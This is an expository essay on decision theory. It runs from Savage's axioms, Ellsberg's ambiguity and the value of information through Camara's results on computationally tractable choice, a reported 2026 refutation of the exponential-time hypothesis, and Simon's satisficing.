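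The man making a six-egg omelette may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil it. Savage handles this by listing more states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. He treats a series of decisions similarly, by replacing "break it into the bowl" with longer plans, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. In theory, then, the agent chooses only once, picking a plan for everything that might happen.

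### Probabilities from preferences

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities in the lotteries are given. Savage starts only from preferences between acts. If these satisfy his axioms, the agent's ranking of acts matches their expected utility under exactly one probability function over the states and a utility function that is fixed apart from its unit and zero point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey had proposed much the same result in 1926, without a full proof.

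The probabilities come from the agent's willingness to bet. Suppose the cook can choose between two bets, one that pays $10 if the egg is rotten and one that pays $10 if a coin lands heads three times in a row. If he prefers the second, he considers three heads more likely than a rotten egg. More tosses allow a finer comparison. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, which he presumably considers equally likely. If he prefers the bet on the egg to a bet on 102 of these sequences, but prefers a bet on 103 of them to the bet on the egg, his probability for a rotten egg is between 0.0996 and 0.1006.

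This works only if his preferences are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions:

- *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act he prefers. In Savage's illustration, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were, so he buys it without knowing. This is the counterpart of independence.
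- *One ranking of outcomes for all states.* Someone packing for a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket only if the picnic is near water. Savage's answer is that owning a bathing suit isn't an outcome, whereas a refreshing swim with friends is.
- *Bets that don't depend on the prize.* If he would rather stake $10 on three heads than on the egg, he would rather stake $1,000 on it too.
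- *Fine divisions.* We must be able to divide the states into events as improbable as we like, which takes infinitely many states. The omelette table has only two, so we have to add something like the coin tosses.

The axioms also cover many acts that nobody could perform. The omelette table has six different outcomes and two states, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 acts, but the cook can perform only three of them. One of the others would produce a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good.

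Savage needs these impossible acts because he defines a preference for one outcome over another as a preference between two acts, one that produces the first outcome in every state and one that produces the second in every state. But he also thought it very important that a person's preferences be settled, at least in principle, by choices between acts rather than by introspection. Nobody can offer the cook a real choice between impossible acts, so we could learn how he ranks most of the 36 acts only by asking him to imagine them.

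### Small worlds

In the scheme's extreme form, the agent decides once how to live, with a plan for every possible history of the universe. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human could come close to doing it, and he thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. People instead isolate a *small world*, a simplified part of the problem, and apply the theory to that. Savage couldn't give general rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was probably a matter of judgment and experience.

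The outcomes in a small world are not really final. In one of Savage's examples, Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep his money. We would usually treat the convertible as a sure outcome, but its value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm and whether illness in the family leaves him short of money.

This can distort the probabilities we infer from his choices. Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer is 50% likely, and a convertible is worth 30 to him in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one, or 20 on average. A bet that wins him the convertible if the summer is dry is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. A lottery ticket that gives him a 75% chance of the convertible, whatever the weather, is worth 0.75 × 20 = 15, so he is indifferent between the two. If we treat "gets the convertible" as a single outcome, we would infer from his indifference that he thinks a dry summer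 is 75% likely.

Savage proved that such distortions can occur even in a small world that satisfies all his axioms. He thought they were unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he knew of no usable test for them and considered that a reason for caution.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that later economists dropped this caution and treated Savage's theory as the only rational way to make any decision. He compares them to people who think the earth is flat because Euclid's geometry works locally. Savage's axioms require an agent's opinions to be consistent but not necessarily accurate, and scientists sometimes give up consistency for accuracy. Physicists, for example, keep both relativity and quantum theory, which conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

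On Binmore's reading of Savage, the agent arrives at its probabilities by thinking hard about what it would believe after each possible course of events. Its first answers will probably conflict, so it adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they all fit a single set of starting probabilities. After that, it needs *Bayes' rule* only so that it doesn't have to remember every answer. The rule gives the probability of E after learning F as P(E and F) / P(F). An agent that starts from arbitrary probabilities can also update by Bayes' rule and stay consistent, but it has little reason to trust the results.

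In a large world, nobody can do this thinking in advance. Binmore's example is Newton, who could hardly have planned what to believe on learning that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add up. Unlimited computing power would overcome Savage's objection, which was about the size of the task, but not Binmore's, because calculating with a list of states doesn't add the ones that are missing. Binmore accepts the theory for games, which he counts as small worlds almost by definition.

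### Ellsberg's urn

Even when the list of states is short and complete, people may not have a probability for each one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people don't follow Savage's axioms and don't wish to. In the best known, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and there are four possible bets:

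| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people he asked preferred a bet on red, which covers exactly 30 balls, to a bet on black, which covers anywhere from 0 to 60. They also preferred a bet on black or yellow, which covers exactly 60 balls, to a bet on red or yellow, which covers anywhere from 30 to 90.

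No probabilities fit both preferences. Let R, B and Y be the probabilities of drawing a red, black and yellow ball. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers $100 to nothing will prefer the bet on red to the bet on black only if R > B. She will prefer the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow only if B + Y > R + Y, which means B > R. Having both preferences also violates the sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair.

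Ellsberg wanted to know whether people would stand by these preferences after thinking them over, so he tried his examples on leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully violated them. Savage had corrected his answers to the Allais problem after learning they were inconsistent, but here he violated his own axioms and, at least when Ellsberg last asked him, stood by his choices.

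### Planning for the worst case

Ellsberg called such situations *ambiguous* because people have some information but little confidence in any particular set of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, represent this by giving the agent a set of probability functions. The agent works out each act's expected utility under every function in the set and ranks the acts by their lowest expected utilities.

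In the urn, the probability of black, b, could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the four bets come out as follows:

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| On red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On black | b | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| On black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This agent prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

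Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms. They keep independence only for mixtures with an act that has the same outcome in every state. They also assume that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it considers any mixture of them at least as good as either. The bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 to this agent. But if a fair coin decides which bet it holds, its chance of winning is ½ × b + ½ × (2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever is in the urn. The agent prefers this hedge to either bet, whereas ordinary independence would require it to be indifferent.

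The rule is very cautious, since an agent that values the bet on black at 0 would pay nothing for it. Ellsberg's own rule took a weighted average of the worst case and the agent's best estimate. If the two get equal weight, and the best estimate is that all three colours are equally likely, the bet on black is worth 1/6, still less than the bet on red.

### The Bayesian reply

*Bayesians* hold that a rational agent always has a single probability function and updates it by Bayes' rule. They can reply that nothing we know about the urn favours black over yellow, so each should have a probability of 1/3, the same as red, and we should be indifferent between the bets in each pair.

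The decision theorist Howard Raiffa added an argument in 1961 that combines the bets by tossing a fair coin:

- Option A is the bet on red if the coin lands heads, and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails.
- Option B is the bet on black if the coin lands heads, and the bet on red or yellow if it lands tails.

Someone with the majority's preferences would rather have A's bet whichever way the coin lands. But whichever ball is drawn, each option wins on exactly one side of the coin. If the ball is red, for example, A wins on heads and B wins on tails. Both options therefore give her a 50% chance of $100 whatever is in the urn, so she has no reason to prefer A.

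Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can consider A and B equally good before the toss and still prefer A's bet after it. But she must then reject the reasoning of Savage's businessman, who buys the property because he would buy it whoever won the election. Many people find that reasoning more convincing than their preferences about the urn, though Savage apparently did not when Ellsberg questioned him.

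The experimental evidence for ambiguity aversion is mixed. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people's dislike of vague bets seems to disappear when they judge one without a clearer bet to compare it with. Binmore and two colleagues found very little ambiguity aversion in 2012, and Binmore thinks it is crucial to minimise any suspicion that the experimenter is manipulating the draw. A subject who expects the experimenter to stack the urn against her choice has an ordinary reason to avoid the vague bet, but for her the state depends on the act, which Savage's framework rules out. These findings count against a universal aversion to ambiguity, but they bear less on Ellsberg's argument about rationality, which requires only that some people understand the axioms and still reject them.

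### What information is worth

An agent with definite probabilities can calculate how much new information is worth to it. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, though this result does not hold for Buchak's risk-weighted agents. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson gave an early version of the argument in 1931.

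Suppose the information can take several forms, e₁, e₂ and so on, and write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for all cases, so the best it can do is

the maximum over a of [P(e₁) × EU(a | e₁) + P(e₂) × EU(a | e₂) + …].

If it looks first, it can pick the best act in each case, and its expected utility is

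P(e₁) × [maximum over a of EU(a | e₁)] + P(e₂) × [maximum over a of EU(a | e₂)] + …

The second quantity can't be lower, because the agent could always look and then do what it would have done anyway. It is higher if the agent might learn something that makes a different act better.

For example, an agent whose utility is proportional to money might be offered a bet that wins 100 or loses 120 at even odds. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, so the agent declines and gets 0. If it could learn the result beforehand, it would bet only when it was going to win, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 = 50. It should therefore pay up to 50 for perfect information.

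Suppose the agent can get a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether the bet will win or lose. Half the time the signal predicts a win, and the bet is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 120 = 56. The other half of the time it predicts a loss, and the agent declines. The signal is therefore worth 0.5 × 56 = 28. The theorem concerns only the average, and the agent will still lose 120 one time in ten, when the signal wrongly predicts a win.

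A weak signal can be worth nothing. If the signal is right 52% of the time, the bet is still worth −5.6 after a favourable prediction, so the agent declines whatever the signal predicts. The signal becomes valuable only when its accuracy exceeds 6/11, or about 54.5%.

The theorem assumes that getting the information takes no money or attention and doesn't change the outcomes or the available acts, as it does when someone spoils a detective novel by reading the last page first. Two farmers might also both benefit from agreeing to share their losses before they know whose field will flood. If a perfect forecast is published first, the farmer whose field will stay dry will no longer agree.

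The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility. Someone who knows that she would panic at an ambiguous medical result and have needless surgery may have good reason not to take the test.

The theorem fails for the worst-case agent too. Suppose it can bet on red or yellow, or on black or yellow, and someone offers to tell it first whether the ball is yellow. Without this information, it bets on black or yellow, which it values at 2/3. If it learns that the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, and updates every probability function in its set, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3, so it bets on red or yellow.

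If the agent accepts the information, it wins if the ball is red or yellow and loses if it is black. Beforehand, it values that bet at only 1/3, so it would pay not to be told. It could avoid this by resolving to bet on black or yellow whatever it hears, but it would then have to act against its preferences if the ball isn't yellow.

### Possibilities that are not on the list

An agent can't put a value on information about a possibility it has never thought of. Suppose the cook thinks there is a one in a million chance that the egg carries salmonella. He can then consider what each act would lead to if it did, pay a tiny sum for a test, and raise the probability if he hears of an outbreak. If salmonella has never occurred to him, his table has no column for it, and he can't use Bayes' rule to decide what to believe when he discovers it, because he has no earlier probability to update. He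 could add a column for "something else", which might make him more cautious in general, but he wouldn't know what outcome to enter for each act.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a formal theory of such discoveries in 2013. They define a state by the outcome of each available act. Two acts and two outcomes give 2 × 2 = 4 conceivable states, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3 × 3 = 9. Their axioms imply that the old states keep the same probabilities relative to one another. They call this *reverse Bayesianism* because the agent adds states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones, the opposite of ordinary updating, which rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

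Suppose the cook had assigned a probability of 0.9 to a good egg and 0.1 to a rotten one, and now assigns 0.05 to a contaminated one. The first two become 0.855 and 0.095, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The theory doesn't determine the 0.05. The ratio also probably shouldn't always stay the same. If the cook thinks of salmonella because he reads that the farm is filthy, he may well consider rotten eggs more likely too. A defender of the theory could separate this into two steps, in which the cook first becomes aware of salmonella and then updates on the news about the farm.

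Binmore expects discoveries to be more disruptive, since an agent that has to think again may change its mind about anything. Immediately after a discovery, he gives the new event a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability of the largest old event that lies within the new one, and the upper is the probability of the smallest old event that contains the new one. If the cook had counted every egg that wasn't rotten as good, contamination now has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.9. Binmore values a bet on the event using an average of the two.

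But "neither rotten nor contaminated" has the same lower and upper probabilities, so the cook would be just as willing to bet that the egg is contaminated as that it is fit to eat. He would need some evidence about how common salmonella is to favor one bet over the other.

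## What the agent is assumed to be able to compute

An agent can list every state, give each one a definite probability, and still not know what to do, because it hasn't worked out what its information implies. The standard theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent's beliefs and utilities determine its choice, however long the calculation would take.

### Certain of every theorem

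The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. An agent that obeys these rules exactly is certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of, including every theorem of arithmetic. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*.

Suppose a bet pays $10 if 8,051 can be divided evenly by some whole number other than 1 and itself. Many people can't tell at a glance, and might pay $5 for the bet. But 8,051 is 83 × 97 in every possible state of the world, so the bet pays $10 in every column of Savage's table. That makes it the same act as accepting $10, and Savage's agent values it at $10.

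Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A probability of 1/10 for each possible digit looks reasonable, but the theory requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine.

We could add a column to the table for each of the ten values the digit might have, though nine of those columns would describe impossible worlds. The agent would then be certain of the formula for pi but uncertain about something that follows from it, which the rules of probability forbid. To allow this, we would have to decide which consequences the agent must notice and which it may miss, and the axioms don't help us decide.

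Calculation is also worthless to a logically omniscient agent. A person considering the bet on 8,051 might pay for a calculator, just as she might pay for a weather forecast. Homo economicus never would, because it would learn nothing from the calculator. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with a remark by Alan Turing, who called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact "spring into the mind simultaneously with it", though he added that the assumption is often useful.

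### Trillions of bundles

The assumption is harmless in the umbrella problem, which has two acts and two states. An agent must compute much more when its decisions affect one another. A shopper deciding whether to buy each of 40 items must choose among 2⁴⁰ bundles, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that evaluated a million bundles a second would need almost 13 days to try them all. With 60 items, it would need more than 36,000 years.

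An agent deciding which of 40 items to buy may not have to try every combination. If the value of each item doesn't depend on what else she buys, she can make 40 separate decisions. In other cases, whether a shortcut exists depends on her utility function.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with n, the length of the problem's description. They call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n² by four, but it squares an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Aaronson compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that the dividing line is rough, since n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is a polynomial and no computer could run an algorithm that slow. In practice, though, polynomial algorithms have usually turned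 out to be usable and exponential ones have not.

*P* is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard, as in Sudoku. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition in a list, where the conditions have forms such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

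Proving that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm is the same as proving that P ≠ NP, and nobody has done it. But most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, as did 88% of the theoretical computer scientists who answered a 2018 poll. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons. Many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed, and finding one would make every problem in NP easy. The post treats the second reason as more compelling.

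### Why a tractable investor must be risk neutral

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Modibo Camara, 2021) examines what happens when homo economicus must choose in polynomial time. The agent makes many decisions at once, and each option is a lottery. It can make each decision independently of the others, with no budget to divide among them. It must have an answer for every menu of this kind, and its answers must maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function.

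Camara's first theorem assumes that P ≠ NP and that the agent is *symmetric*, meaning that it cares how much it gets but not which decision the amount comes from. Such an agent can be tractable only if its utility is a sum of separate terms:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with this utility function can make each decision as if the others didn't exist, which economists call *narrow bracketing*.

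Requiring utility to be a sum of separate terms, one for each asset, is a severe restriction on an investor who cares only about her total income, because it makes her risk neutral. The value to her of an extra dollar from one asset can't depend on what the other assets pay. But those assets can make her total as large or as small as we like, so an extra dollar must be worth the same to her at every total.

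An insurer with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility faces the same problem. It can easily evaluate one contract. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) describes an insurer with n clients, whose claims may all depend on a common cause, such as the severity of this summer's wildfires. Whether the insurer should accept one contract then depends on which others it accepts. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best set of contracts in every case.

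To prove results like this, Camara shows that an agent able to make the choices could also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-hard. One such problem, MAX 2-SAT, is to answer a set of yes-or-no questions so as to meet as many demands as possible, where each demand accepts either of two answers. For illustration, suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Carol, and faces three demands:

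1. Invite Ann or invite Bob.
2. Leave out Ann or invite Carol.
3. Leave out Bob or leave out Carol.

Now take an agent that can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is 1 if it gets any fruit and 0 otherwise. We draw one of the demands at random, and for each guest we let the agent choose between two lotteries that pay in fruit:

| Lottery | Demand 1 drawn | Demand 2 drawn | Demand 3 drawn |
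|---|---|---|---|
| Invite Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invite Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Invite Carol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave out Carol | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent gets fruit exactly when its choices meet the demand we drew, so its expected utility is the share of the demands it meets. With three guests, it's easy to see that inviting Ann and Carol but not Bob meets all three demands. But if an agent could always maximise its expected utility in polynomial time, however many guests there were, it could also solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Camara extends the argument to every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate terms.

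People do bracket narrowly. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between gaining $240 for certain and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between losing $750 for certain and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds, with a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

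Camara's theorem predicts this kind of behaviour, but it can't directly explain it here, because two choices have only four combinations. At most, it could explain the behaviour indirectly, if people brought to the laboratory a habit that saves work in larger problems.

### When breaking the axioms pays

An investor who isn't risk neutral can't always find her best option. She could obey the axioms by maximising a different, tractable utility function, or she could use a rule of thumb that breaks them. Camara's fourth theorem compares these two approaches. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in NP, even with a polynomial-length cheat sheet for each input length. This assumption, written NP ⊄ P/poly, is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

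Suppose the investor's utility is the square root of her total income, and she faces 100 decisions whose results all depend on a single draw from 102 tickets. In each decision she can choose a "spread" option, which pays $1 if a particular ticket that no other option uses is drawn, or a "bunched" option, which pays $1 if ticket 101 or 102 is drawn.

| Way of choosing | Result | Expected utility |
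|---|---|---|
| Bunched every time | 2/102 chance of $100 | 0.196 |
| Spread every time | 100/102 chance of $1 | 0.980 |
| Bunched once, then spread 99 times | 101/102 chance of $1 | 0.990 |

If she maximises a sum of separate terms that rise with income, she always chooses the bunched option, because she prefers two tickets to one. She then gets a fifth of the expected utility she would get by always choosing the spread option. With 10,000 decisions, she would get only a fiftieth. Camara shows that any tractable agent that obeys the axioms treats some large group of its decisions separately, so we can construct the same problem within that group. As the number of decisions grows, the share of the best payoff that the agent can guarantee falls to zero.

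The last row of the table shows what an agent following a *greedy* rule would do. The agent takes the decisions in order, accounts for the choices it has already made, and treats all later decisions as paying nothing. It chooses the bunched option first, since that gives a utility of 1 on two tickets instead of one. At the second decision, another bunched option would raise utility from 1 to about 1.41 on those two tickets, a total gain of 0.83. The spread option would raise utility from 0 to 1 on a new ticket, a gain of 1, so the agent chooses it at this and every later decision.

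Camara proves that the greedy rule gets at least half the maximum expected utility if extra income never lowers utility and adds less the more income the agent already has. The rule breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, just as the agent in the bread and wine example put bread before wine. Gustafsson found no outright money pump against agents who violate continuity, so one might try to save the rest of the theory by dropping that axiom.

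Camara combines two approaches in a rule that computes both the choice of a tractable agent that obeys the axioms and the greedy choice, then takes whichever is better for the investor. When the decisions can be made independently, this rule never does worse than the agent that obeys the axioms. It sometimes does better, and it guarantees half of the best payoff. The rule's standard for choosing changes with the menu, so its choices don't fit any fixed ranking.

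The theorem is a problem for anyone who recommends the axioms to agents with limited computing power. It doesn't undermine the axioms as a standard for an agent with unlimited computing power, since that agent would take the best option. Camara concludes in *Tractable Choice* that we need other definitions of rationality, and some researchers have designed rules specifically for limited agents.

### A hypothesis that fell in October 2026

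Symmetry makes sense for income, since a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another, but not for shopping. A woman deciding where to live may want sunscreen if she chooses Los Angeles and a winter coat if she chooses Chicago. She can still avoid most of the computation by planning her purchases separately for each city and then comparing the cities. With ten cities and 40 yes-or-no purchases that don't affect one another, she evaluates about 800 options instead of 11 trillion combinations. Camara calls such methods *dynamic choice bracketing*.

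To measure how entangled an agent's decisions are, Camara draws a dot for each decision and joins two dots if the agent can't value those decisions separately. He then deletes dots and merges joined ones until every remaining dot is joined to every other. The largest number of dots that can remain is the *Hadwiger number*. His third theorem shows that if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, dynamic bracketing can maximise expected utility in polynomial time, given a suitable cheat sheet. It doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about hard problems.

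The second theorem is the converse, but it depends on an unproved assumption, the *non-uniform exponential-time hypothesis*. If that hypothesis is true and the Hadwiger number grows faster than the logarithm, maximising expected utility is intractable. The ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. The non-uniform version extends this to algorithms that are given extra information that depends only on the length of the input.

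Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one whose running time is 2 to the power of a function that grows more slowly than n, and a proof-checking program has verified a formal version. The algorithm needs no extra information for each input size, so it also refutes the non-uniform hypothesis.

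Camara's second theorem is therefore no longer proven. Its conclusion may still be true, because the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its implications false, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A weaker version of the theorem survives. Camara's argument turns an agent whose decisions have a Hadwiger number of h into a solver for MAX 2-SAT with h variables. If h grew as fast as some fixed power of the number of decisions, such as its square root, this solver would contradict the assumption that NP ⊄ P/poly. It is now unclear what happens at intermediate rates of growth, for instance if h grows like the square of the logarithm of the number of decisions.

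The other results still hold, though the proof of the fourth theorem needs one change. The first theorem assumes only P ≠ NP, which the new algorithms don't contradict because they still take much longer than polynomial time. One step in the proof of the fourth theorem uses the second theorem to show that a tractable agent treats a large group of its decisions separately, and the weaker version of the second theorem is enough for that step. The guaranteed share of the best payoff still falls to zero, though perhaps more slowly than Camara calculated. Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so a later version may replace the refuted assumption.

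None of this helps an actual shopper or insurer. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for finding the shortest route through a set of cities, or for Subset Sum, which is closely related to packing a bag.

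The refutation affects how much we should trust the remaining assumptions. Researchers had also failed for many years to find an algorithm like the new ones, so their failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem now seems slightly weaker evidence that P ≠ NP. The other argument, that one such algorithm would make all of NP easy, is as strong as before.

### How much do the hardest cases matter?

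All these results concern the worst case. A problem counts as intractable if every algorithm is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare. Camara considers an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. One objection is that a sensible person would stop after a minute and choose something adequate. He replies that such a person is tractable but not rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice from every menu, so the objection is to the definition of rationality.

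The reply is correct, but it matters less to an economist who only wants to predict behaviour, since an agent that maximises expected utility on 99% of menus is close enough. The hard menus may also be rarer than the theory suggests. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, outside of code-breaking, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP. But an economist can't assume that people avoid the hard menus when someone else designs them. In Camara's example, a holding company describes its profits in terms of a routing problem, so an investor would have to solve the problem to know what the shares are worth.

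Another objection is that people aren't computers. Camara answers that his theorems don't require them to be. If someone could reliably make choices that he classifies as intractable, we could translate hard problems into menus, as with Ann, Bob and Carol, and read the solutions from their choices.

It is harder to say what data could show that an agent is intractable. Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman studied consumers who buy goods on a budget, without risk. They proved in 2011 that if a finite set of purchases fits maximising some utility function, it also fits maximising a tractable one. So to explain a shopper's receipts, an economist never needs a utility function that no computer could maximise. Camara accepts a similar point about his own agents, since a tractable rule can store the best choice from each menu in any finite list.

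But finite data can still conflict with his first theorem. Suppose an investor cares only about her total income and can use each of two assets to bet on heads or tails of the same coin toss. An agent that brackets narrowly considers each bet alone, so it doesn't care whether the two bets match. If she strictly prefers to bet on heads with one asset and tails with the other, her utility isn't a sum of separate terms. One such hedge shows that, if P ≠ NP and her choices are tractable, she must violate the axioms on some menu, though we may never see which.

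### People packing knapsacks

Psychologists and economists have tested whether problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people. Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts used the *knapsack problem* in a 2016 experiment. Each item has a weight and a value, and participants try to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

Suppose the weight limit is 10 kg, and the items are a lamp that weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and two books that each weigh 5 kg and are worth $7. A simple rule is to keep adding the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. Under this rule, we pack the lamp first, which leaves no room for a book, so we end up with $9 instead of the $14 we would get from the two books. If we pack one book first, the lamp no longer fits, so the rule adds the other book and gives the best answer. Murawski and Bossaerts measured each problem's difficulty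 by the number of items someone has to place correctly before the simple rule can find the rest of the best answer.

Participants did worse on the problems that were harder by this measure. Only a minority found the best set, and those who did often seemed not to realise it. This makes sense, because adding up a bag's value is easy, but showing that no other bag is better can take as much work as solving the problem from scratch. Juan Pablo Franco, Bossaerts and colleagues reported in 2022 that measures of computational hardness also predicted how long people took, and how often they were right, when solving packing problems, route-planning problems and a version of the satisfiability problem.

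These findings count against homo economicus as a description of people, since an agent that computes without effort would find all these problems equally easy. They are weaker evidence for the particular line Camara draws, because people struggled with problems too small for the difference between polynomial and exponential growth to matter. The knapsack problems had about a dozen items, so at most a few thousand possible combinations, which a computer can search in an instant.

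### Computing utilities and equilibria

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent who obeys the axioms has a utility function, but not that anyone could compute it. Camara proves that if the agent also chooses in polynomial time, an efficient algorithm can compute its utilities to any accuracy. The algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a choice between an outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Each answer can halve the range of possible values for the outcome's utility, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale.

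Exact ties are more difficult. If an agent knows two utilities only through better and better approximations, there is no general procedure for determining whether they are equal or differ by an amount too small to have shown up yet. Completeness still requires the agent to determine which is the case.

When several agents interact, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may choose at random. His proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in the 2000s that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for that whole class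 or proved that none exists. Equilibria are much easier to find in some games, including two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Economists often predict that players will reach an equilibrium without explaining how. Camara takes the hardness results to suggest that players in complicated games are unlikely to reach one, whatever method of reasoning or learning they use. If some method always worked quickly, we could simulate it on a computer and have a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. Binmore accepted Savage's theory for games because the players can list everything that might happen, but they may still be unable to work out what to do.

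## Rationality for agents with limited time and memory

An agent that can't work out its best option still has to choose. *Bounded rationality* is the study of choice by agents with limited time, memory, information or computing power. The economist Herbert Simon set out an early version in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued there was no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations economists attribute to them, and he proposed an alternative.

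### Stopping at good enough

Simon's agent has an *aspiration level*, the least it will settle for. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level, a procedure Simon later called *satisficing*. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

Looking only for a good enough option can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ sequences. When he looked only for a clearly winning line in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

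Sometimes satisficing is also optimal. Suppose a woman selling her house gets one offer a week, which is equally likely to be any amount from $200,000 to $300,000. Each week of waiting for an offer costs her $2,000, and buyers she turns away don't come back. Let R be the price at which she is indifferent between selling and waiting. At that price, the expected improvement from one more offer must equal the cost of waiting for it. The next offer beats R with probability (300,000 − R)/100,000, and when it does, it beats it by (300,000 − R)/2 on average. So

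(300,000 − R)² / 200,000 = 2,000,

which gives R = $280,000. Other aspiration levels do worse:

| Lowest offer she accepts | Average wait | Average price | Average price less costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 2 weeks | $275,000 | $271,000 |
| $280,000 | 5 weeks | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| $295,000 | 20 weeks | $297,500 | $257,500 |

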